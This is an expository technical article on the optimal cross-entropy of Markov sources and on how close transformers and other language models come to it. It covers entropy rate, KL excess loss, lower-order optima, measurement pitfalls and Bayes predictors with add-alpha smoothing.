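# Near-optimal cross-entropy on Markov sources: what it means for a language model and how it is measured

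## Markov sources, next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a fragment of a word, or a single character) that could come next. Cross-entropy, the standard score for these predictions, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Nobody knows the lowest possible score on ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. In a Markov source, each token is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on a fixed number of tokens before it, and anyone who has those probabilities can calculate the lowest possible score. Researchers therefore train language models on sequences generated from Markov sources and measure how close the models come to that minimum. Most of these models are transformers,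 the neural network design behind current large language models.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, credit the idea of treating text this way to Andrei Markov, who in 1913 sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and computed how the chance of a vowel depended on the one or two letters before it. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), built a series of approximations to English, starting with letters picked at random and then adding the statistics of single letters, pairs, triples and words. The resemblance to English grew noticeably at each step. He also made up small artificial languages, which he thought "useful in constructing simple problems and examples". This is closer to how researchers use Markov sources today. English is not a Markov source of any fixed order, since, as Jurafsky and Martin point out,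 the next word can depend on something arbitrarily far back. The true next-symbol probabilities are known for an invented source but not for English.

### The source and its long-run frequencies

Call the set of possible tokens the alphabet, and let S be its size. A source has order k if the last k tokens are all that matters for the next one:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_{n+1} \mid x_{n-k+1},\dots,x_n).$$

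Those k tokens are the context, and the next-token distribution for a given context is its transition row. There are $S^k$ contexts, and each row has $S-1$ free numbers because it sums to 1. A source with two tokens therefore needs two numbers at order 1 and 256 at order 8. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) tested orders up to 8 in *Transformers on Markov Data*. Their "conditional k-gram" predicts from k previous tokens, unlike a textbook "trigram model", which predicts from two and so has order 2.

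The running example is a first-order Markov chain on two tokens, 0 and 1, from *Attention with Markov* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024). It moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.5 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.8.

| Previous token | Next token is 0 | Next token is 1 | Long-run share of this context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.385 |

The last column is the stationary distribution. In the long run the chain must leave 0 as often as it returns, so $0.5\,\pi_0 = 0.8\,\pi_1$. Together with $\pi_0+\pi_1=1$, this gives $\pi_0 = 0.8/1.3 = 0.615$ and $\pi_1 = 0.5/1.3 = 0.385$. The starting token has little effect after a few steps. If the chain starts at 0, the probability of finding it at 0 after one, two, three and four steps is 0.5, 0.65, 0.605 and 0.619, which approaches the limit of 0.615.

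Only some sources settle down like this. Shannon's conditions are, roughly, that the source can get from any context to any other and that its returns to a given context do not follow a fixed period. When both hold, one very long sequence has the same statistics as a large collection of separate ones, so either can be used to estimate an average.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and the difference between them

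If an event has probability p, the quantity $-\ln p$ measures how surprising it is: zero for a certainty, large for something rare. Entropy is the average surprise under a distribution,

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

If the previous token is unknown, the two possible values of a token in the example chain have probabilities 0.615 and 0.385, and the entropy is 0.666 nats.

Someone who sees the previous token can do better. After a 0 the next token is a fair coin toss, with entropy 0.693. After a 1 it is fairly predictable, with entropy 0.500. Conditional entropy is the average of these row entropies, each with the long-run share of its context as its weight:

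$$0.615 \times 0.693 + 0.385 \times 0.500 = 0.619 \text{ nats}.$$

Knowing the previous token can therefore reduce cross-entropy by only 0.047 nats per token on this chain. Tokens further back provide no additional information, so 0.619 nats per token is also the chain's entropy rate, the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach.

Entropy depends only on the source, but cross-entropy also depends on a model, which assigns probability $q(x)$ to a token $x$ that occurs with probability $p(x)$. The cross-entropy for one context is $-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$, and for the whole source it is the average over contexts. For example, a model that always gives each token probability 0.5 has a surprise of $\ln 2$ on every token, so its cross-entropy is 0.693. Its probabilities match the source's after a 0 but not after a 1.

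The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on how wrong it is:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The name comes from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, whose 1951 paper appears among the references of Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information*. After a 0 the crude model's divergence is zero. After a 1 it is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193$. Since 1s make up 38.5% of the contexts, the average is 0.074, and

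$$0.693 = 0.619 + 0.074.$$

For every source and model, cross-entropy equals the source's entropy rate plus the average KL divergence between the rows of the true transition matrix and the model's predictions. The first term does not depend on the model. The second term, the excess loss, is never negative and is zero only if the model's predictions match the true rows in every context that occurs.

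KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping p and q would change the value after a 1 from 0.193 to 0.223. Cross-entropy requires the order used here, with the true distribution first, which penalizes overconfidence heavily. A model that gives probability zero to a token that sometimes occurs has an infinite cross-entropy, however good its other predictions are.

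Cross-entropy scores the probabilities a model assigns, so it can separate models that have the same accuracy. Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is easy to explain, and some experiments report it. On the running example, the best strategy guesses 0 after a 1 and anything after a 0, and is right 61.5% of the time. Always guessing 0 is right just as often. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares small transformers with two accuracy baselines on a chain with four tokens. Each token repeats with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives way to the next one in a cycle. Accuracy does separate the baselines there, since always guessing the same token is right 25% of the time and the best strategy is right 75% of the time. But a model that gives the repeat a probability of 0.55 would have the same accuracy as one that gives it 0.75.

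### Nats, bits and perplexity

Papers report the same quantity in different units: natural logarithms give nats, and base-2 logarithms give bits. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so dividing a value in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits. The entropy rate of the example chain is 0.619 nats, or 0.893 bits. The crude model's cross-entropy is 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, $e^{\text{nats}}$ or $2^{\text{bits}}$. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as a weighted average branching factor, meaning the number of equally likely options that would leave the model equally uncertain. A model that always gives each of two tokens probability 0.5 has perplexity 2, and the best possible predictor on the example chain has perplexity 1.86. A difference in cross-entropy corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. The crude model's cross-entropy is 0.074 nats above the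 optimum, so its perplexity is 7.7% higher. For small gaps, each 0.01 nats adds about 1% to perplexity.

Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple count-based models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On held-out text, the model that ignores context had a perplexity of 962 (6.87 nats per word), the one that sees one previous word had 170 (5.14 nats), and the one that sees two had 109 (4.69 nats). We can't tell from these results how much lower a perfect predictor's cross-entropy would be. Shannon tried to find this limit for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having people guess the next letter of a text from what came before, which gives an estimate rather than an exact value.

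### How a transformer predicts and how training changes it

A transformer first replaces each token of the prefix with a vector, a list of learned numbers, and supplies information about positions. Then come several layers, each with two main parts. In the attention part, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier positions, with weights that depend on learned similarity scores. In the feed-forward part, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one score per token of the alphabet. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, and the result is a probability distribution. To answer 0.8 and 0.2 after a 1, as the example chain requires, the score for 0 has to exceed the score for 1 by $\ln 4$, about 1.39. (Softmax with finite scores never outputs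 an exact zero. If a source forbids some transition, a transformer can approach the true row but not quite reach it.)

Training adjusts the numbers used in these steps, which are called parameters or weights. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Large Language Models*, the model receives the true prefix at every position, the loss there is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true next token, and gradient descent changes the weights to lower the average loss over a batch of text. The target is always a single token, never the true row of transition probabilities, but single tokens are enough for the model to learn that row. In the example chain, a 1 is followed by a 0 in eight cases out of ten, so the average loss after a 1 is lowest when the model gives 0 a probability of 0.8.

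The transformer is not told that the data are Markovian. Makkuva and colleagues stress that it can use the full past for its prediction even when only the last token is relevant, so it has to learn the order of the source from the data, along with the rows of the transition matrix.

### One fixed source or a fresh source for every sequence

Experiments differ in where the training sequences come from, and this changes what a low loss means.

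With a fixed source, all training and test sequences come from the same chain, so the model can store the transition rows in its weights. For an order-1 source, it can look up the right row from the current token alone. Makkuva and colleagues use a fixed source. On a chain with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.8, they found that the attention part of their one-layer transformer contributed only about 1% of the size of that layer's output, and the rest came from the current token.

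A lookup table like this is suited only to the source it was learned from. If a model that has perfectly learned the rows of the 0.5 and 0.8 chain is then tested on sequences from the 0.2 and 0.3 chain, its cross-entropy would be 0.893 nats, against an optimum of 0.545. A model that always predicts 0.5 would do better, at 0.693 nats.

With fresh sources, every sequence comes from a new chain. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated new transition rows for each training sequence, mostly with a vocabulary of two or three tokens. They drew each row from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible row equally likely. Rajaraman and colleagues do the same at higher orders, with an independent row for each of the $S^k$ contexts. Memorizing a row doesn't help, because later sequences use different ones. The model has to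 estimate the rows from each sequence, for example by checking what followed earlier occurrences of the current context.

This is in-context learning, which Jurafsky and Martin define as learning that improves performance without gradient-based updates to the parameters. The training objective stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that in-context learning uses the conditional distribution that next-token training has already produced.

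The weights can still encode what the sequences have in common. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) identifies this as the family of sources and the prior, which is the probability distribution that each new source is drawn from. For example, if every training sequence records tosses of a coin whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, the weights can encode that no other bias occurs, and a few tosses are then enough to tell which coin it is. The natural standard of comparison also changes, from a predictor that is given the true transition probabilities to the Bayes predictor, which is given the family and the prior but not the source of the current sequence.

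When each sequence comes from a fresh source, the reported loss also depends on which positions are averaged. On a fixed order-1 source, a well-trained model can give the right row of the transition matrix from the first token on. On fresh sources, even the best predictor does poorly at the start of a sequence and improves as evidence accumulates. Edelman and colleagues average the loss over all positions, while *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) trains only on the prediction after the last token, where the model has the most evidence. Losses computed in these two ways are not comparable, even for the same sources.

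In an intermediate case, the training sequences come from a finite pool of chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on pools of different sizes, with each chain having ten tokens. With a small pool, the network ended up memorising the chains. It used the sequence to identify the chain, then retrieved that chain's rows from its weights. With a large pool, it estimated the rows from the sequence itself, which also worked on chains it had never seen. At intermediate sizes, it first learned the general method, then shifted gradually to memorisation with more training. During that shift, the loss on the pool keeps falling while the loss on new chains rises, so experimenters have to test on chains from outside the pool before claiming in-context learning.

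## Calculating the lowest possible loss for a known source

Finding the lowest possible cross-entropy for a fixed source with known transition rows takes a short proof and a little linear algebra. The proof compares the model's prediction with the true row at one position, then averages over positions. Makkuva and colleagues give it for a two-token alphabet and order 1, and the same steps work for any alphabet and order.

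### Why the entropy rate is the minimum

Suppose the tokens so far end in the context c. The next token is a with probability $p(a\mid c)$, whatever came before the context. The model may use the whole past, and it gives token a the probability $q(a)$. Its expected loss at this position is $-\sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln q(a)$. Adding and subtracting $\ln p(a\mid c)$ inside the sum splits it in two:

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln q(a) = -\sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln p(a\mid c) + \sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln\frac{p(a\mid c)}{q(a)}.$$

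The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true row, and the second is the KL divergence between the true row and the prediction. Averaged over all the pasts the source can produce, the first is the entropy rate and the second is the excess loss. The row entropy depends on the past only through the context c, so the entropy rate is the average of the row entropies, weighted by the long-run share of each context.

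The excess loss can't be negative, because $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive t, with equality only at $t=1$. Setting $t=q(a)/p(a\mid c)$ and summing over the tokens that can follow c gives

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a\mid c)} \le \sum_a q(a) - \sum_a p(a\mid c) \le 0.$$

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for these tokens sum to at most 1, while the true ones sum to exactly 1. Equality requires $q(a)=p(a\mid c)$ for every token. So no model's cross-entropy can be below the entropy rate, and a model reaches that rate only if it predicts the true next-token probabilities after every past that can occur.

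To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must predict the correct probabilities after every context that occurs, not just on average. In the running example chain, a 1 is followed by a 0 with probability 0.8. Suppose a model gives 0 a probability of 0.9 half of the time and 0.7 the other half, depending on irrelevant earlier tokens. Its average prediction is correct, but the variation raises the loss by 0.013 nats per token, averaged over the whole sequence. Predictions after contexts that never occur do not affect the loss.

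If the model's prediction depends only on the context, the excess loss has an exact formula:

$$\sum_c \pi(c)\sum_a p(a\mid c)\ln\frac{p(a\mid c)}{q(a\mid c)},$$

where $\pi(c)$ is the long-run share of context c. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013), a paper on simplifying Markov chains, uses the order-1 version to compare two chains. A transformer's prediction can depend on everything earlier, so experimenters average the divergence over sampled sequences instead. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* does this for order-2 chains with five tokens.

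### The calculation for order k

An order-k source becomes a first-order chain if each k-symbol context counts as a single state. For example, if an order-3 source is in context abc and produces d, it moves to context bcd. Shannon described sources this way, with states that stand for the "residue of influence" of earlier letters. There are $S^k$ states, but each has at most S successors. The calculation then has three steps.

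1. Write down the transition row of each context.
2. Find the long-run share of each context from the balance equations

$$\pi(x_2,\dots,x_{k+1}) = \sum_{x_1}\pi(x_1,\dots,x_k)\,P(x_{k+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k),$$

together with the requirement that the shares sum to 1.

3. Calculate the entropy of each row and average these entropies, with the shares as weights:

$$\text{entropy rate} = -\sum_{c}\pi(c)\sum_a P(a\mid c)\ln P(a\mid c).$$

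*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) states the balance equations in this form and notes that they have a single solution if the chain can get from any context to any other.

For an order-1 source with two tokens, the steps reduce to one formula. If the chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability u and from 1 to 0 with probability v, the entropy rate is $\frac{v\,h(u)+u\,h(v)}{u+v}$, where $h(u)$ is the entropy of a coin with bias u. In the running example, u = 0.5 and v = 0.8, so the entropy rate is 0.619 nats.

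Makkuva and colleagues build a simple order-2 source by interleaving two independent copies of a first-order chain, one on the odd positions and one on the even positions. Each token then depends on the token two places back and not on its immediate neighbour. With two copies of the running example, the four contexts look like this:

| Context (older token first) | Long-run share | Next token is 0 | Next token is 1 | Row entropy |
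|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.379 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 01 | 0.237 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 0.148 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 |

The shares satisfy the balance equations. For example, the source enters 00 from 00 or from 10, and 0.379 × 0.5 + 0.237 × 0.8 = 0.379. The weighted average of the row entropies is again 0.619 nats, because interleaving two chains doesn't make either harder to predict.

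A two-token source of order 8 has 256 contexts, which a computer can handle easily. An order-2 source with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion. An exact calculation therefore needs a small vocabulary and a low order, or special structure like the interleaving above.

Another way to find the shares is to start from any distribution over contexts and apply the transition probabilities until it stops changing. This fails for periodic sources. In an example of Shannon's, the letter a leads to b with probability 1/3 and to c with probability 2/3, and b and c always lead back to a. A chain that starts at a is at a after every even number of steps and never after an odd number, so the distribution keeps oscillating. The balance equations still have a solution, with shares of 1/2 for a, 1/6 for b and 1/3 for c. Only a's row has any entropy, and a's share is 1/2, so the entropy rate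 is half that row's entropy, or 0.318 nats.

### The best loss with a shorter context

A predictor that uses only the last j tokens must make the same prediction for all contexts that end in the same j tokens. Its best prediction is the average of those contexts' rows, weighted by how often each context occurs. The order-j optimum $H_j$ is the average entropy of these averaged rows, weighted by how often each row applies. With j = 0, only one row remains, the stationary distribution of single tokens. For the running example, $H_0$ is 0.666 nats, which is the best loss of a unigram model, a predictor that gives every position the same distribution.

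Seeing an additional token can't hurt, because the predictor is free to ignore it. Therefore

$$H_0 \ge H_1 \ge \dots \ge H_k,$$

and $H_k$ is the entropy rate. Shannon proved that this sequence never increases, for sources in general. (His $F_N$ counts the predicted symbol as well, so it corresponds to $H_{N-1}$.) Makkuva and colleagues point out that the drop from $H_0$ to $H_1$ is the mutual information between neighbouring tokens. For a two-token chain of order 1 it is zero only if u + v = 1, when both rows are the same.

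The loss need not fall evenly as context grows. In the order-2 switching chain, each token differs from the one two places back with probability 0.8. Both tokens are equally common, so $H_0$ is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Suppose a predictor is given only the previous token, and it is 0. The full context is then 00 or 10, with equal probability. The next token is 0 with probability 0.2 after 00 and 0.8 after 10, so the averaged row is a fair coin toss and $H_1$ is also 0.693. With both tokens, the loss falls to 0.500, so the entire improvement of 0.193 nats comes from adding the second token of context. This makes the chain a hard test for training, which can stall at such a lower-order optimum.

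| Source | $H_0$ | $H_1$ | $H_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, order 1 | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Two interleaved copies of it, order 2 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.619 |
| Switching chain, order 2, switches with probability 0.8 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Switching chain, order 1, switches with probability 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

A context of k tokens is enough exactly when $H_k$ equals the entropy rate. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* takes this test from earlier work. Two neighbouring values can agree before $H_k$ reaches the entropy rate, so their agreement is not a reason to stop calculating. On the order-2 switching chain, for example, $H_0 = H_1$ might suggest that the tokens are independent, although they are not.

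*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, 2024) proves a lower bound on the loss of unigram models, which ignore context. The theorem applies to any ergodic source, roughly one whose long sequences all have the same statistics. For sequences of m characters, the best unrestricted model has a total loss of $H(P)$, the entropy of the whole sequence. Every unigram model has a total loss of at least $m\,H(\pi)$, where π is the source's stationary distribution over single characters. The unigram bound follows from the same decomposition as before, with a single context. If the model always gives character a the probability $Q(a)$, its expected loss per character is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln Q(a)$, which equals $H(\pi)$ plus the divergence between π and Q. (The paper's unigram models also assign a probability to the length of the sequence, which can only add to the loss.)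 The bound applies only to models over single characters, and a unigram model over longer tokens can beat it.

A first-order switching chain shows how much worse a unigram model can be than the optimum. The chain changes token with probability 1 − δ, so it alternates almost perfectly when δ is small. Both tokens are still equally common, so the best unigram loss is 0.693 for every δ.

| δ | Entropy rate | Excess loss of the best unigram model | Unigram loss divided by entropy rate |
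|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 12.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.685 | 88 |

As δ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, while the excess loss never exceeds 0.693 nats.

### What counts as near-optimal

Researchers call a model's cross-entropy "near-optimal" if it differs little from the entropy rate, if its ratio to the entropy rate is close to 1, or if it is close to the cross-entropy of the best model in a restricted class. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

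*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) requires the difference between cross-entropy and entropy to be no more than a fixed allowance. Its losses are totals over complete strings, so an allowance of 10 bits on a string of 1,000 tokens is 0.01 bits per token.

In the tokenization paper, Rajaraman and colleagues compare loss to the optimum as a ratio. In one experiment, they looked for the smallest transformer whose loss came within 10% of the optimum in 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The data came from a first-order switching chain that switches with probability 0.8. The optimum for this chain is 0.500 nats, so the cutoff is 0.550 nats.

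The two criteria can disagree. For example, if a model of the switching chain with δ = 0.01 gives the rare outcome a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, its excess loss is only 0.025 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 2.5%. But the entropy rate is 0.056 nats per token, so the model's loss is 44% above the optimum and fails a 10% criterion. The opposite can happen on a source with a high entropy rate. If the optimum is 5 nats per token, a model with an excess loss of 0.3 nats is within 6% of it, even though its perplexity is 35% higher than necessary.

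The additive excess is the average divergence from the true rows, so it is the natural measure of whether a model has learned the source. The ratio matters for compression, where cross-entropy in bits is roughly the length of the compressed file. In the δ = 0.01 example, files compressed with the model would be about 44% longer than the best possible ones.

Either criterion can also be too lenient to show that a model uses context. On the running example, the best unigram model is 0.047 nats, or 7.6%, above the entropy rate, so it would pass a 10% criterion without learning anything about transitions. One of the guarantees that Rajaraman and colleagues prove allows slightly more than twice the optimal loss. On a switching chain with an entropy rate of 0.500 nats, that permits a loss of 1 nat, but a model that always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol achieves 0.693. Comparing a threshold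 with $H_0$ and the other lower-order optima before choosing it can reveal this problem.

The restricted-class sense can be much further from the ordinary one. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources with 64 tokens, where each token stands for a pair of values and the two values follow independent chains. They then tested the transformers on sources with randomly permuted token labels, which broke this pair structure. A predictor that still assumes two independent chains can't get its excess loss below

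$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where U and V are the values it reads from the current token, and U′ and V′ the values it reads from the next. The first two terms are the best loss from predicting each value from its own predecessor, and the last is the source's actual entropy rate. For one group of sources this limit was 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits, and that of the Bayes predictor was 2.299. The transformer was therefore within about 0.01 bits of the best predictor for the sources it had trained on, and 2.3 bits above the entropy rate of the source in front of it.

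### Traps in comparing a loss with the calculated value

Even a perfect predictor can appear to miss the entropy rate, or to beat it.

The first k tokens of a sequence have no complete context. If the source starts in its stationary distribution, the lowest possible total loss over n tokens is

$$H_0 + H_1 + \dots + H_{k-1} + (n-k)\,H_k.$$

On the order-2 switching chain, the perfect predictor's expected loss is 0.693 nats on each of the first two tokens and 0.500 on each later one. Its average over a sequence of ten tokens is 0.539, an apparent excess of 0.039 nats. Over 1,024 tokens the apparent excess is below 0.0004. An imperfect model's excess loss also splits into a part from the opening tokens and a part from the later ones. *Sparse Markov Models for High-dimensional Inference* (2022) uses the exact identity for two stationary chains, in which the divergence between their distributions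 over n tokens is the divergence over the first k, plus (n − k) times the average divergence between rows. Leaving the opening tokens out of the score removes the perfect predictor's apparent excess. Feder and Urbanke, whose chains have order 1, give the model the first token and start scoring at the second.

Sequences that don't start in the stationary distribution visit the contexts in the wrong proportions at first. For example, a chain that moves from 0 to 1 with probability 0.01 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.02 has an entropy rate of 0.070 nats. If every test sequence starts at 0, a perfect predictor's average loss over the first 100 predictions is 0.066 nats, about 6% below the supposed minimum, because the chain changes state so rarely that it spends most of those steps at 0, where the next token is easier to predict. Makkuva and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming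 a stationary start. For order 2 and above, the whole starting context has to be drawn from the stationary distribution over contexts. Drawing each token separately with the right frequency is generally not enough. Feder and Urbanke start several of their sources from uniformly random tokens, but they define excess loss as the divergence from the true row at each position, so the start doesn't create a spurious gap.

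Transitions with probability zero contribute nothing to the entropy, since $x\ln x$ tends to zero as x does, but software that evaluates 0 × ln 0 directly will return an error or an undefined value. A model that gives zero probability to a possible transition has an infinite cross-entropy, so *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* restricts its divergence formula to models that avoid this, and *Model Reduction for the Chemical Master Equation* (2022) gives the same warning for chains in continuous time. Giving a small probability to an impossible transition adds little to the loss. In Shannon's example, b always leads to a, and a model that gives this transition a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.010 nats to its loss each time b occurs.

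A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a little of that loss always remains in a transformer. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) makes a similar point about training data. If some token never follows a given context in the dataset, the training loss of a linear softmax model stays above the entropy of the data for all finite weights, and can approach it only as the weights grow in a suitable direction. This can happen even if the source has no forbidden transitions, because a finite dataset may not contain every rare transition.

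Mixing logarithm bases causes the crudest errors. Rajaraman and colleagues use natural logarithms, while Feder and Urbanke report bits. Comparing the unigram model's 0.666 nats on the running example with the optimum of 0.893 bits makes a model that ignores context appear to beat the best possible predictor. Conversely, a perfect model's loss in bits looks 44% too high next to an optimum in nats. A measured loss almost exactly 1.44 times the calculated minimum is therefore a reason to check the units before looking for a fault in the model.

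## Choosing the reference when every sequence has a new source

The entropy rate is a fair target for a model trained on one fixed source. When the experimenter draws new rows for every sequence, even the best predictor starts with a loss above the entropy rate. For example, in a two-token source, a row drawn with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely has an average entropy of exactly 0.5 nats. The first time the row's context occurs, the best prediction is 0.5 for each token, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats. The excess of 0.193 nats comes from the task and is not evidence against a model.

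The Bayes predictor doesn't have the rows either, so it is a fairer reference.

### The minimiser of the training loss

Write θ for all the transition probabilities of one source and w(θ) for the prior. The Bayes predictor gives a whole sequence the average of the probabilities that the possible sources give it, and its next-token prediction is a ratio of two such averages:

$$Q_B(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \int P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad Q_B(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{Q_B(x_1,\dots,x_t,a)}{Q_B(x_1,\dots,x_t)}.$$

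Equivalently, one can weight each possible source by its prior probability times the probability of the tokens so far under that source, then average the sources' predictions with those weights. The weights, rescaled to sum to 1, are the posterior distribution over sources.

For each training sequence, the experimenter draws θ and then the tokens, and the model receives only the tokens. Among sequences that begin with a given prefix, a share $Q_B(a\mid\text{prefix})$ continues with token a. The argument for fixed sources therefore applies with $Q_B$ in place of the true row. The model's expected loss after a prefix is the entropy of $Q_B$ plus the KL divergence from $Q_B$ to the model's prediction q. The divergence is zero only when $q=Q_B$, so the Bayes predictor is the unique minimiser of the training loss. The model needs no information about the prior beyond the training sequences.

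A model's excess loss then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(P_\theta\,\|\,q)}_{\text{excess loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(P_\theta\,\|\,Q_B)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(Q_B\,\|\,q)}_{\text{gap to Bayes}}.$$

Feder and Urbanke use this split throughout their experiments. When the test sources come from the training prior, the gap to Bayes can't be negative on average over that prior, but it can be negative for particular sources. For instance, if a test uses only fair coins, a model that always predicts 0.5 beats the Bayes predictor for uniformly distributed biases, though its expected loss is above the coin's entropy on every biased coin.

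The relevant prior is the distribution of chains in the actual training data. If the training set contains few chains, the predictor that minimises the training loss is a Bayes predictor for those chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, found a threshold in model size and in training-set size above which transformers estimated the transition probabilities from the sequence instead of memorising training patterns. Below such a threshold, a large gap to the Bayes predictor for the full range of chains more likely reflects memorisation than poor counting.

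### Independent rows and add-α smoothing

The integral has a simple answer when the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a common choice. With parameter α, this prior gives a row p a density proportional to $\prod_a p_a^{\alpha-1}$. Every row is equally likely when α = 1. Smaller values of α put more density on rows that concentrate on a few tokens, and larger values put more on rows close to uniform.

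Suppose a context has occurred n times so far, and token a has followed it $n_a$ times. A row p gives these observations the probability $\prod_a p_a^{n_a}$. Multiplying by the prior density gives $\prod_a p_a^{n_a+\alpha-1}$, which is again a Dirichlet density, with parameter $n_a+\alpha$ for token a. The mean of a Dirichlet distribution is each parameter divided by their sum, so

$$Q_B(a\mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \frac{n_a+\alpha}{n+S\alpha}.$$

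This is add-α smoothing, or Laplace smoothing when α = 1. Counts from other contexts drop out because the experimenter draws the rows independently.

For example, an order-1 source with three tokens might produce the sequence a b a c a b b a a b c a, which contains eleven transitions.

| Context | Followed by a, b, c | Raw frequencies | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 3, 1 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.23, 0.54, 0.23 |
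| b | 2, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.43, 0.29, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 |
| c | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 |

After only two observations, raw frequencies assign zero probability to b and c following c, so the loss would be infinite if either appeared there. Under the uniform prior, each still has a probability of 0.2. The prior fixes the value of α. If the true prior is uniform and a model adds 0.5 instead of 1 to each count, its gap to Bayes after c is 0.030 nats.

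How quickly does the unavoidable part shrink? For a context that has occurred m times, with m large, the estimate of $p_a$ has a random error with variance of about $p_a(1-p_a)/m$. For small errors the KL divergence is roughly $\tfrac12\sum_a(\text{error}_a)^2/p_a$, and its expected value is then $\tfrac12\sum_a(1-p_a)/m = (S-1)/(2m)$. After t tokens, a context with long-run share π(c) has occurred about π(c)t times. It is also the current context a fraction π(c) of the time, so it contributes

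$$\pi(c)\cdot\frac{S-1}{2\,\pi(c)\,t} = \frac{S-1}{2t}.$$

The share cancels, and the sum over all $S^k$ contexts is

$$\text{unavoidable excess loss} \approx \frac{S^k(S-1)}{2t}\ \text{nats per token}.$$

The numerator is the number of free parameters in the source. A coin has one, so the formula gives 0.0028 bits after 256 tosses. Feder and Urbanke calculated the exact value for a coin with bias 0.4 and the uniform prior, and also got 0.0028 bits.

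The approximation is poor when contexts have occurred only a few times. For a single row on two tokens with a uniform prior, an exact calculation gives:

| Earlier occurrences of the context, m | Unavoidable excess (nats) | Approximation 1/(2m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | – |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 |

For a two-token source of order 8, each context occurs only about four times in 1,024 tokens. The formula gives 0.125 nats in this case, which is much too high, though the true value is still far from negligible. These values are averages over the prior, so rates that hold for the worst source in a family need a separate analysis.

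### A model that matches the smoothed counts

Transformers can compute smoothed counts of this kind with attention. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) tested Mamba, an architecture that instead reads a sequence once and keeps a running state of fixed size. They drew chains with independent Dirichlet rows and measured the absolute difference between each model's loss and that of add-α smoothing. A one-layer Mamba matched the smoothing formula closely throughout the sequence, for every Markov order they tried. A two-layer transformer matched it less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed to match it.

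Mamba's success came mostly from its convolution, which combines the last few tokens before the state update. The full model failed without the convolution, while a stripped-down version that kept only the convolution succeeded. The convolution's window has to span k + 1 tokens because recording what followed a k-token context requires having the context and the next token together.

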